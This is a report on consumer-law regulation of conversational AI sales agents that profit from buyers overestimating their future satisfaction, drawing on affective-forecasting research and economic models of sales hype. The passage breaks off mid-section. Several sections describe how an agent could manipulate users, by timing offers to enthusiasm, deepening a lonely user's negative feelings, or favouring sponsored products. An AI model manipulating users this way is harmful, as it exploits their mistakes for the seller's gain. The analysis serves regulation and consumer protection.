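# Regulating persuasive AI that exploits people's mispredictions of future satisfaction

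## Selling through conversation, and three cases to test the law

A sales agent is a conversational AI system that recommends or sells products or subscriptions on behalf of a business. Suppose a fitness company runs one, and a user excited about her resolution to get in shape starts chatting with it. The agent sells her an annual plan for $240. Everything it tells her about the plan is true, the terms are clear, and cancelling is easy. But the company predicts from its data that she will use the plan for five weeks.

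If she trained all year, the plan would cost her about $4.60 a week. The company forecasts that she will train for so few weeks that each one will cost her $48. She has misjudged how much she will train, and the seller has a better estimate than she does. Nobody has lied to her, and the small print contains no surprises.

Her mistake is a satisfaction gap, which is predicted satisfaction (how much a buyer expects, when buying, to enjoy or use the product) minus experienced satisfaction (how much the buyer actually enjoys or uses it later). Gaps have several psychological causes, including projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much future tastes will resemble present ones. Sellers profited from such gaps long before chatbots existed, but they can now hold a separate conversation with every buyer, at any hour, with access to the buyer's history. The question for regulators is whether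 consumer law, much of which targets false claims and concealed terms, covers a sale that involves neither.

### How sales agents earn money

Advertising is the most visible source of income. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free tier and its low-cost Go tier. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels every ad as sponsored, separates it from the answer and does not let it influence the answer's content. Annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on the service, which had over 1.2 billion weekly users. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial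 Intervention*, found in OpenAI's documentation that advertisers pay per thousand showings or per click, through an auction that also weighs how relevant the ad is to the conversation.

Qiu and Mei, of the University of Michigan, compared the main assistants' official advertising policies as of May 2026 and found that they differed considerably. Microsoft places ads below its Copilot assistant's answers and adds a line explaining how the ad connects to the conversation. Google can show ads above and below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. Perplexity lets users buy products in the chat but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear there, and Anthropic promises to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. No company disclosed an open auction for placing paid text inside an answer, although computer scientists have designed several.

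Commissions work differently, because the money depends on a completed sale. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, and promised to keep users' conversations away from advertising. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as booking, buying and negotiating for its user. Six weeks after the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse, that shopping was its most common use and that the average purchase exceeded $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee whenever Muse helps them complete a sale, while basic use stays free for consumers, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). An agent that takes instructions from the buyer while the seller pays for each sale is at least partly a sales agent,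 even if its users don't see it as one.

AI companies also sell subscriptions and upgrades to higher tiers. OpenAI first offered Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, in a $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2, 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20. Advertising can also lead people to upgrade. A ChatGPT user who dislikes the ads can move to a more expensive plan, or stay on the free tier and accept fewer messages a day. These systems are expensive to run, so companies are under strong pressure to find income. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

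Most of this money arrives before anyone can know how satisfied the buyer will be. Advertisers pay when an ad is shown or clicked, commissions depend on the sale, and a seller can collect the full price of an annual plan on the first day. A monthly charge at least gives the buyer a regular chance to cancel, but she has to notice the charge and act on it.

How much selling already happens this way depends on what one counts. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to US retail sites had grown 91% in a year. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reported that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while AI agents placed about one order in 6,150. For now, people mostly take advice from a machine and place the order themselves, so the advice is the thing to watch. Retailers' own agents are also spreading.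 The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) says that brands with such agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers in the week around Black Friday. That number comes from Salesforce, which sells the agents, and firms that adopt them early may have been growing faster anyway.

Surveys suggest that many people use chatbots for buying advice. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a July 2026 poll of 2,338 US adults. Among those who use AI at least occasionally, 57.5% had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. Both figures count people who have ever done so, so they don't measure how likely a particular conversation is to end in a sale.

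### Why a conversation is unlike a screen

Regulators already use the term "dark pattern" for a website or app design that leads users into choices they did not intend or would not make if informed. A typical example is a checkout button that also enrolls the shopper in a paid membership without clearly indicating it. The Federal Trade Commission alleged something similar in the Amazon Prime case, which Smith (2025) covered in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*. The definition fits some sales by chatbot, but it is harder to apply to the fitness plan. The buyer intended to buy the plan, and whether she was "informed" depends on whether that includes knowing the seller's forecast of her own behavior.

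A checkout page also shows most people much the same design, so an investigator can take a screenshot and have volunteers try it. A sales agent writes a new pitch for each user. If someone mentions a wedding in June, a fitness chatbot can present the plan as preparation for the wedding; if someone else complains of back pain, it can talk about posture. Both pitches may be accurate. OpenAI already uses similar material to choose ads in ChatGPT, matching them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads, separately from the system that writes the answer. Advertisers never see the conversations, but the platform's own software processes them.

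Memory extends this over months, and an agent that can start a conversation can also choose when to make an offer. OpenAI writes in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask." Its examples favor the buyer. In one, a Dot notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A seller whose agent had the same memory and could also start conversations could make an offer on the evening when a customer has just made a resolution or feels alone. Companies can also bar offers at certain moments. When OpenAI began testing ads, it made them ineligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

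The largest practical difficulty in checking what a sales agent does is that there is no fixed page to inspect, because what the buyer reads depends partly on what the buyer types. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. An inspector who happened to phrase a question that way could find nothing wrong while ordinary customers still got sponsored recommendations.

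Qiu and Mei offer a way of stating what an inspector would be looking for. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, including the conversation so far. The term do(π) means that someone has intervened in the system for a commercial purpose, and do(∅) means that nobody has. The formula compares how likely the assistant is to recommend or select the product in each condition. A single transcript cannot show the difference because it records only one condition. Qiu and Mei also distinguish four levels at which an intervention can work: mentioning a product, framing the content around it, steering the user toward an action, and slowly shaping what the user prefers. Product mentions are the easiest to spot and label, and both the companies and the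 researchers who design ad auctions have concentrated on them. Qiu and Mei do not treat all commercial influence as harmful. People with little time may well benefit when an assistant points out a suitable product.

Their measure, however, has no term for how the buyer fares after the recommendation, which is the whole problem in the fitness plan. Chat logs lack the same information. Tannenbaum, whose company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, examined 67 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which people sought help with a purchase. The assistants offered options, places to buy or a conditional preference in 52 of them and never advised anyone to drop or postpone the purchase. No user later wrote that they had bought anything or given up the idea. The sample is small and mostly about hotels, and a single AI assistant labeled it, so the counts are weak evidence about assistants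 in general. More importantly, an outsider with only the transcripts would not know whether these people bought, let alone whether they were pleased. A seller that also has payment and usage records could find out.

### Who enforces consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, along with more specific statutes such as those on online subscriptions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers consumer finance, where federal law also bans abusive practices. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer statutes and some federal ones. In the European Union, national authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission coordinates them when a practice crosses borders, and it supervises the largest online platforms itself under the Digital Services Act.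 The United Kingdom's main enforcer is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which since April 2025 has been able to rule that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court.

### The three test cases

These authorities use different legal concepts: deception, consent to recurring charges, unfairness, abusiveness, manipulation, and rights to withdraw from a contract. A convenient example can easily make any one of them look adequate, so this report tests each against the same three sales.

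In the fitness plan case, described at the outset, a chatbot sells a $240 annual plan to a user who is enthusiastic about a resolution. All claims are true, the terms are clear and cancelling is easy, but the seller predicts from its data that she will use the plan for only five weeks. The case is designed to exclude the usual grounds for complaint, leaving only the buyer's enthusiasm and a forecast that the seller has and she lacks. That forecast may be wrong for her, since some buyers with the same profile will keep training all year.

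In the companion upgrade, a companion chatbot, one built to act as a friend or partner, offers a lonely user a $20-a-month tier as the user says goodbye, and speaks of how close they will become. Over a year the tier costs as much as the fitness plan, but the two cases differ in the timing of the offer and the user's relationship with the chatbot. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, calls this business "affection as a service" and mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Users can form this kind of attachment without mistaking the program for a person. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private, though she knew it was a program. Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, wants to ban undisclosed promotion in such intimate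 exchanges. The companion upgrade is harder than the cases he has in mind because the chatbot makes its offer openly. Its talk of future closeness is also a prediction about the user's feelings, which neither side can check on the day of the sale.

The sponsored recommendation case concerns a shopping assistant that labels paid products "Sponsored", praises them warmly and raises doubts about their rivals. The label discloses the payment but not its influence on the comparison, so the case combines the most visible of Qiu and Mei's levels, the product mention, with the less visible level of framing. Assistants can show this kind of favoritism. *Just Ask for a Table* recounts a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a soft nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*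 (2026) studies the question with people choosing books. A buyer could discover the overpriced flight by comparing fares. Warm praise for a blender or a pair of headphones instead influences how much she expects to like the product, which she can check only after weeks of use.

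## How people mispredict their own satisfaction

Psychologists call a prediction about one's own future feelings an affective forecast. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) divides it into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually get the first right and often the second. They go wrong mainly on strength and duration, and a buyer needs both to judge what a product is worth to her. The woman who buys the fitness plan may be right that she will enjoy training, but it is harder for her to predict how much she will enjoy it in March.

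### Telling the gap apart from other disappointments

The satisfaction gap is predicted satisfaction minus experienced satisfaction, so both have to be measured on the same scale. A buyer who expects to complete 150 workouts and completes 15 has a gap of 135 workouts, but we can't tell from that number how much she enjoyed the 15. The gap is negative when a product turns out better than the buyer expected.

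A customer's disappointment is weak evidence that she made a forecasting error, because people end up disappointed for many reasons. Suppose she buys an exercise plan. If she did not know that the plan was only for runners, she lacked a fact about the product, and a better description would have helped. If she breaks her ankle in the sixth week, her forecast may have been sensible. If she discovers that she prefers swimming, she has changed her mind, and whether she also made a forecasting error depends on how predictable the change was. When most people who sign up in early January lose interest by mid-February, a buyer who never considers that she might do the same has made a forecasting error.

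Weak self-control is the hardest of these to separate from misprediction. Some buyers know they will be tempted to skip sessions, pay in advance to push themselves, and skip anyway. Others don't expect to be tempted, so they mispredict their own behavior and end up with a satisfaction gap.

Averaging over many buyers removes most of the effect of luck, since accidents and pleasant surprises roughly cancel, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection. People tend to buy products they overrate and pass over those they underrate. Even shoppers whose guesses are right on average across all products will therefore be somewhat disappointed in the ones they buy. So a seller can find from its records that customers used a product less than they expected to, but this doesn't establish that a psychological bias was the cause. To establish that, researchers have to vary something about the buyer at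 the moment of choice, such as whether she has eaten.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They put this in a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state she will be in when she consumes it, and s′ is her state now. The function u gives how much she enjoys c in a given state, and ũ is her prediction of that enjoyment. The number α ranges from 0, where she predicts perfectly, to 1, where she assumes she will feel about the product exactly as she does today.

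Hunger makes a convenient test because it comes and goes at predictable times. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. Some chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. The researchers told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

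| | Snack comes when hungry | Snack comes when full |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose when hungry** | 78% | 42% |
| **Chose when full** | 56% | 26% |

These percentages come from Loewenstein and colleagues. Calculating from the head counts in the original paper gives 44% and 54% in the two mixed cells, but the pattern is the same. The figure for people who were hungry but would be full next week was 42%, most of the way from 78% to 26%. Treating the percentages as measures of enjoyment, which is only a rough approximation, gives an α of about 0.3 for this group and about 0.4 for people who were full but would be hungry.

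The same experiment separates projection from self-control. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again on the spot. Of the people who were full both times and had originally picked fruit, 62% switched to an unhealthy snack. Their appetite had not changed, so they could have predicted what they would want a week later from what they wanted at the time. Read and van Leeuwen conclude that these people had tried to impose a healthy choice on their future selves and then backed out when the snack was in front of them, rather than misjudging what they would want. Only the difference between advance choices made when hungry and those made when full is evidence of projection.

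Studies of supermarket shoppers provide evidence from real purchases. In an early study, Nisbett and Kanouse compared shoppers' lists with what they bought and found that the longer people had gone without food, the more they bought beyond the list, although obese shoppers showed the opposite pattern. Gilbert, Gill and Wilson then manipulated hunger by asking some shoppers to eat a muffin before going in. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) report, in an earlier version of their paper, that unplanned items made up 34% of purchases for shoppers who had eaten the muffin and 51% for those who had not. The muffin did not change the food on sale, the prices or what shoppers knew about either. However, the experiment measured what shoppers bought, not how satisfied they were with it later, and some of the hungry shoppers may have bought food to eat right away and enjoyed it.

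A further experiment by the same three psychologists suggests how the mistake comes about. They asked people how much they would enjoy spaghetti with meat sauce the next morning or the next evening. According to Wilson and Gilbert, participants first considered their present appetite and then corrected for the time of day. Hungry people corrected too little. When they also had to do another mental task, they barely corrected at all and expected to like spaghetti for breakfast as much as for dinner. A buyer following a lively conversation may have less attention to spare for such corrections, although this experiment did not involve sales.

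Projection bias can push a single decision in either direction, since a person in a flat mood may turn down something she would have loved. Loewenstein and colleagues explain why it still tends to cause too much buying. How much a person values a durable product varies from day to day. She can decline it on ten dull days and buy it on the eleventh, when she feels enthusiastic, and returning it is usually harder than buying it was. This pattern describes the fitness plan well. It also gives sellers a reason to create that enthusiasm artificially, a possibility the same economists have modeled.

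People also underestimate how much ownership will change their tastes. In a study by Loewenstein and Adler, students looked at a coffee mug and said how much they would sell it for if they owned it. After a delay, they received the mug and answered again. The average price rose from $3.73 to $5.40 at Carnegie Mellon University and from $3.27 to $4.56 at the University of Pittsburgh. A customer who buys something knowing she can return it may not foresee how reluctant she will be to part with it.

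### Impact bias

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings. The usual explanation is that people focus on the event and forget the rest of their lives. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022) reviews research in which residents of California and the American Midwest reported almost identical life satisfaction, yet both groups expected Californians to be happier by about 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. They thought of the weather more readily than of everyday matters such as commuting and in-laws. People also underestimate their ability to recover from unpleasant events.

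Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied students at a university that assigns dormitories at random. Shortly before the draw, students predicted on a seven-point scale how happy they would be a year later in various dormitories. Wilson and Gilbert report that students assigned to undesirable dormitories had predicted an average of 3.43 but later reported 5.37, while those assigned to desirable ones had predicted 5.96 and reported 5.45. The students had focused on differences between the dormitories, such as location and looks, but their happiness depended more on their social life, which they had wherever they lived. A shopper comparing two pairs of headphones on the features that differ could make the same error. The error was much smaller for good outcomes than for bad ones, though, so it may also be smaller for purchases, which are normally meant to be good.

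*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) includes the closest study to an ordinary purchase. The researchers asked 40 undergraduates to name an important purchase they were considering and to predict how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without it. The 11 who made the purchase were less happy than they had predicted (6.23 against 8.18), while the 29 who did not were happier than they had predicted (6.65 against 5.32). The two groups did not differ detectably in happiness, although the students had expected a wide difference. Eleven buyers is a very small sample, and the students chose whether to buy, so the comparison between the groups is not an experiment.

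Praise for a product can change how much people enjoy it, because expectations can shape experience. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which people looked at six cartoons, three fairly funny and three not. Viewers told to expect very funny cartoons rated the weak ones as highly as the good ones, and a hidden camera recorded more amusement on their faces. In the sponsored recommendation, the shopping assistant's praise could therefore raise both the buyer's predicted satisfaction and her later satisfaction, leaving a smaller gap between them than one would guess. But when a product falls far short of the praise, people may enjoy it less than if they had expected nothing in particular.

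### Overestimated use

People also misjudge how often they will use what they pay for. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) provides the best-known evidence, using the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members could pay a flat monthly fee, pay for a year in advance or pay by the visit. At two of the clubs, a ten-visit pass cost $100, or $10 a visit.

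The economists looked at 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid full price or close to it. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423, partly because members were slow to cancel after they stopped coming.

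Gym members who pay too much per visit have not necessarily mispredicted how often they would go. They may dislike paying for each visit, or may want a fee they have already paid to motivate them to go. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a California shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. Average attendance in the club data was 4.17. The two numbers come from different people, and nobody checked how often the 48 actually went. When asked to suppose that they would go five times a month, a realistic forecast, 30 of them preferred the ten-visit pass, but 18 still preferred a $70 monthly fee.

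The economists think overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation of their results as a whole. They concede that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of the results, but not the forecasts in the mall. That rival explanation would still be a concern for regulating sales agents, since it would mean that a persuasive person at the front desk can cause the same overpayment.

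Members who chose the annual contract, which most resembles the fitness plan, did better. They paid $15.22 a visit in their first year, but over their whole membership they paid no more on average than they would have with ten-visit passes. They attended somewhat more often early on, and their contracts ended unless they signed up again. Buying an annual plan is therefore not proof of a mistake, even when the average buyer uses it less than once a week.

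### Whether the questions create the error

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that question wording produces part of the impact bias found in much of the research. A typical study asks people how happy they will be "in general" some time after an election or an exam. With the election on their minds, people may think the question is about their feelings toward it. When researchers ask about general happiness again after the election, people answer about their whole lives, of which the election is only one part. The two answers then differ even if each is accurate for the question people thought they were answering. *Accuracy and Artifact* proposed that people can predict the intensity of their feelings about a particular event.

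Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critique had left out many studies that contradicted it, miscoded some of those it included, and used a flawed scheme for classifying studies. They also said that it had averaged together experimental conditions designed to produce opposite effects.

Before this dispute began, Meyvis and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on it. One week before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked voters how happy they would be about the outcome a week after the vote. They later asked how happy the voters actually were about it. Both questions were specifically about the election, as the critics would later want. The 73 supporters of John McCain, who lost, predicted an average of 1.89 on a nine-point scale and reported 2.73, so they still overestimated their unhappiness, though by less than a point.

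Later work by two of the critics, Heather Lench and Linda Levine, narrows the disagreement. According to a summary of their grant on Grantome, a database of research grants, they found in preliminary studies that people overestimate how often and for how long they will feel an emotion, but are far more accurate about how intense it will be. The 2012 critique had already allowed that people may overestimate duration, so that point was never really in dispute.

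The semester-long purchase study asked about happiness in general, so the critique applies fully to it, and the study may overstate how badly people predict their satisfaction with the product itself. A buyer who predicts that she will love a new pair of headphones may be nearly right about the first evening. Buyers are more likely to be wrong about the annual plan and the companion upgrade, because they are paying for months of interest, and both sides agree that people overestimate how long interest lasts. Attendance records also avoid the wording problem, because they do not depend on how anyone understood a question.

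### Why experience often fails to teach

People make these errors even about states they have experienced thousands of times, such as hunger and fullness. Loewenstein and colleagues cite this experience in rejecting the idea that the mistakes are merely sensible uncertainty about the unknown.

People have to notice an error to learn from it, but Meyvis and colleagues found that they tend to misremember their predictions as closer to how they actually felt. Before the 2005 Super Bowl, 19 Philadelphia Eagles fans predicted how happy they would be five days after a defeat, averaging 3.95 on a seven-point scale. The Eagles lost, and the fans reported 4.89. They then remembered having predicted 4.47, roughly halfway between the two. In another experiment, students listened to either Mozart or a somber piece by Mahler while they recalled how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama won the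 2008 Democratic nomination. Those who heard Mahler remembered expecting to be less happy. People appear to reconstruct an old forecast from their current mood, which makes it seem more accurate than it was.

Over the semester, the students with planned purchases learned something: their belief that an important purchase affects one's happiness fell from 5.50 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale. Most of this learning occurred among those who remembered their forecasts fairly accurately. Their belief fell by 0.71, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.27 among students with poor recall.

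Reminding people of their earlier predictions helps them correct later ones. In a last experiment, people exaggerated how much the taste of one jellybean flavor would depend on the flavor before it. The researchers showed some of them their original predictions after the tasting, then asked everyone to make similar predictions about ice cream. Those who had seen their original predictions corrected themselves more. When a customer talks to a sales agent, the chat log may contain a similar record ("I'm going to go four times a week"), and the company may hold usage data to compare it with, but the company decides whether she sees the two together.

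Other people don't notice that their forecast was wrong because they misremember the outcome. Meyvis and colleagues cite vacationers who overestimated how much they would enjoy a bicycle trip and later recalled enjoying it as much as they had hoped. Such a customer might give the trip five stars and book again, and a satisfaction survey weeks later would miss the gap between expected and actual enjoyment.

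Gym members learn something about their habits. In the group that DellaVigna and Malmendier followed into a second year, annual members who stayed visited 5.98 times a month, compared with 4.36 for the whole group in its first year. The cost per visit fell from $15.22 to $11.32. Much of this change came from light users leaving when their contracts ended. These users may have recognized their mistake without becoming better at predicting their future behavior.

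### How much buyers differ

The size of the satisfaction gap varies across products and people. Even within the snack experiment, the rough value of α depends on whether people were hungry or full when they chose. People can also err in the other direction, as when well-fed shoppers underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). A lonely user saying goodbye to a companion chatbot is more like a hungry shopper, because both have a strong feeling when the offer arrives, but this comparison is a conjecture until someone tests it on loneliness. Prompting can also improve people's predictions. In research by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, healthy people who thought carefully about how one adapts to illness made predictions closer to what patients reported.

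Buyers of the same gym contract varied widely in how much they used it. Among the 866 monthly members in the gym data, the tenth who got the best value paid $7.73 a visit or less, and the tenth who got the worst paid at least $121.73. The median was $21.89. About one member in ten came as often as the people in the mall expected to go, and a quarter came at most slightly more than once a month. The flat fee was the right choice for one member in five. If the fitness company's customers are similar, a warning that most buyers soon give up would be accurate overall but wrong for many of the people who read it. Before customers pay, a forecast based on each one's own history could distinguish some of those who would keep going from those who would give up.

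## How a seller profits from the mistake, and when that is a wrong

A fitness company whose customers overestimate their future enthusiasm can either wait for them to arrive excited or excite them itself. Loewenstein and colleagues modeled the second strategy in the 2000 version of their paper on projection bias. They used a car dealer as their example, but the reasoning applies to most things people pay for once and use for months.

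### A dealer who sells excitement

The dealer sets a price, P, and works to get the customer excited, which the economists call "sales hype". The customer then either buys the product, with no right to return it, or leaves for good. If she buys, her use of the product is worth μ to her each month. She also enjoys the excitement of owning it, which is worth φ in the first month and then fades, with only a fraction γ surviving from each month to the next. Each month's delay reduces the value of a benefit by a factor δ, either because she is impatient or because the product may break or get lost.

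Adding up all the months, she should buy if

μ/(1 − δ) + φ/(1 − δγ) ≥ P

Projection bias, whose strength is again α, leaves the first term alone and inflates the second. The customer partly assumes that she will always be as excited as she is in the showroom, so she buys if

μ/(1 − δ) + [(1 − α)/(1 − δγ) + α/(1 − δ)]φ ≥ P

Suppose the product costs $300 and the dealer creates $20 of excitement, which halves each month (γ = 0.5). Let δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The buyer's predictions are then wrong from the second month on.

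| Month | Excitement she predicts | Excitement she feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| 4 | $11.25 | $2.50 |
| 12 | $10.00 | $0.01 |

After discounting, the excitement is worth $36.36 to her in total, but she expects $118.18. People should therefore buy if they would get at least $26.36 a month from using the product, and they do buy from $18.18. The difference of $8.18 follows from the model's general formula for the mistake:

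αφδ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ)

A customer who would get $20 of value a month from the product expects benefits worth $318 but receives $236, so she loses about $64 on the purchase. A customer who would get $28 of value a month also overestimates her benefits by $82, expecting $398 and receiving $316, but she still comes out $16 ahead.

The mistake is larger when there is more hype, a stronger bias, or a longer-lasting product. It is also larger when excitement fades faster, because the customer's mood in the showroom is then a worse guide to the months ahead. If 90% of the excitement remained after each month instead of 50%, the difference would shrink from $8.18 to $4.74.

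A dealer who knows about the bias has a reason to increase the hype. Each extra dollar of first-month excitement adds $1.82 to what an unbiased customer will pay and $5.91 to what a biased one will pay. Each increase in hype takes more effort than the last, so he stops when the higher price no longer justifies the extra effort. He therefore hypes the product more when customers are biased.

The seller also raises the price, because his customers now think the product is worth more. If $300 is his most profitable price when he creates $20 of excitement, his best price for equally excited but unbiased customers would be about $259. This result assumes that he has no competitors and that the value people get from using the product is spread evenly from zero to some maximum. The economists prove that once he has adjusted both hype and price, the range of customers who buy by mistake is wider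 than if he had treated them as unbiased.

Gyms may be selling yearly passes to take advantage of people who are currently enthusiastic about working out. Gym records partly support this. In their first year, annual members paid about $15 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, but they did not overpay on average over their whole membership. The model implies that a mandatory delay before a sale becomes final would make hype less profitable.

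### Excitement fitted to each buyer

The dealer cannot see how useful the product will be to any particular customer, so he gives everyone the same price and the same hype, and wastes some effort on people who would have bought anyway. An AI sales agent with access to a user's history can target its effort better. At a price of $300, with the same bias, a customer who would get $28 a month of value from the product needs about $3 of excitement before she buys. One who would get $20 needs $17, and one who would get $10 needs $34. An agent that adjusted its effort to close each sale would therefore press hardest on the people who would benefit least from the product. A human salesperson might decide that such customers aren't worth the time, but another chat message costs a company very little.

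In practice, rather than calculate φ, the agent could estimate a user's mood from her messages, wait until she seemed enthusiastic, bring up the goal she cared about most and see how she reacted. If she replied warmly to "imagine how you'll feel in June", it could keep talking about June. It might also exploit unpleasant feelings. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that a conversational agent's pessimistic language can put people in a negative emotional state that makes them more likely to comply. A chatbot might sell a lonely user the companion upgrade as effectively by making her evening sound emptier as by describing how close they will become.

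Advertisers were interested in people's moods long before this. A leaked document reportedly showed Facebook identifying when young users felt stressed, defeated or anxious and using those feelings to target ads. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) discuss the document in *Algorithmic Harm*, according to CEME's review of the book, *'Algorithmic Harm' by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*.

Economists usually treat the highest price a person will pay as a measure of what she wants and can afford. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019), the law professor Oren Bar-Gill argues that this price also depends on her mistakes. He imagines two people who would benefit equally from a health club and will each go no more than once a month. One knows this, but the other believes he will go at least once a week, so he will pay more. A pricing algorithm that learns what each will pay charges the second person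 extra for his error.

A seller can profit from a buyer's mistake without knowing it is a mistake. Bar-Gill points out that the seller needs to know only the total amount each person will pay, not how much of it reflects preference and how much misperception. A company could therefore train an AI sales agent to maximize sales and end up targeting mistakes that nobody at the company had thought about.

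Personal prices also change how much the buyer loses. In the standard theory, a monopolist who knows exactly what everyone will pay leaves each buyer with no gain, since the price equals the benefit. A buyer who overestimates the benefit ends up with a loss. The customer who would get $20 a month from the dealer's product believes it is worth $318 when it is worth $236, so a dealer who knew this could charge her $318. Some people will even buy products that are worth less to them than they cost to make. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine (*Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, 2024) that personal pricing is acceptable when it means charging poorer customers less, because it lets them buy things they otherwise couldn't afford.

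Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) extend the argument from prices to the choice of products. An algorithm that predicts what people will buy could tell someone with diabetes about a treatment that suits her, or find the people most likely to fall for an ineffective baldness cure. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* concludes that tailoring offers to individuals is generally beneficial when buyers are well informed and rational, and often harmful when they are not. Real markets lie between these extremes. The same buyer can be an expert on headphones and far too optimistic about how much she will exercise, so it is better to ask which mistakes she is likely to make than whether she is a sophisticated consumer.

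Excitement that fades quickly can help or hurt a buyer, depending on how she pays. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that repeatedly offers products to the same user. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature hides their faults for a while. The platform can tell which products are glossy from data on similar users, and the user does not realize this. If the gloss wears off quickly, she soon discovers that a product is bad, so the platform gains little by pushing it, and its knowledge benefits her overall. If the gloss lasts, the platform steers her toward glossy products and leaves her worse off than she would be if it lacked that knowledge. A larger selection then harms her further, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

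The dealer's customer, in contrast, pays everything at the start, so losing interest quickly only increases her regret. The fitness plan is similar. The companion upgrade is closer to the platform model, because a user who loses interest within a month can cancel after paying $20. She is at greater risk from a relationship that stays promising for a year but never becomes what the chatbot described.

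### Informing, persuading, manipulating and exploiting

These models show who loses money, but a sale can disappoint a buyer even when the seller has done nothing wrong. Judging the seller requires looking at how the sale came about.

An agent informs a user when it gives her facts that bear on her decision, including inconvenient ones, such as how soon most members stop using the plan. It persuades her when it tries to change what she believes or does, which is not wrong in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes persuasion as rational when its goals are transparent and the evidence convinces people only if it survives their scrutiny. It describes manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

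People can manipulate each other openly, although many definitions say that manipulation is hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) as covertly undermining someone's decision-making. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ten ways a man might get a friend to do what he wants. In one, he makes clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she refuses. In another, he points out something she fears about the alternative and heightens that fear. The shopping assistant that raises doubts about rival products may be doing much the same, even with its "Sponsored" label.

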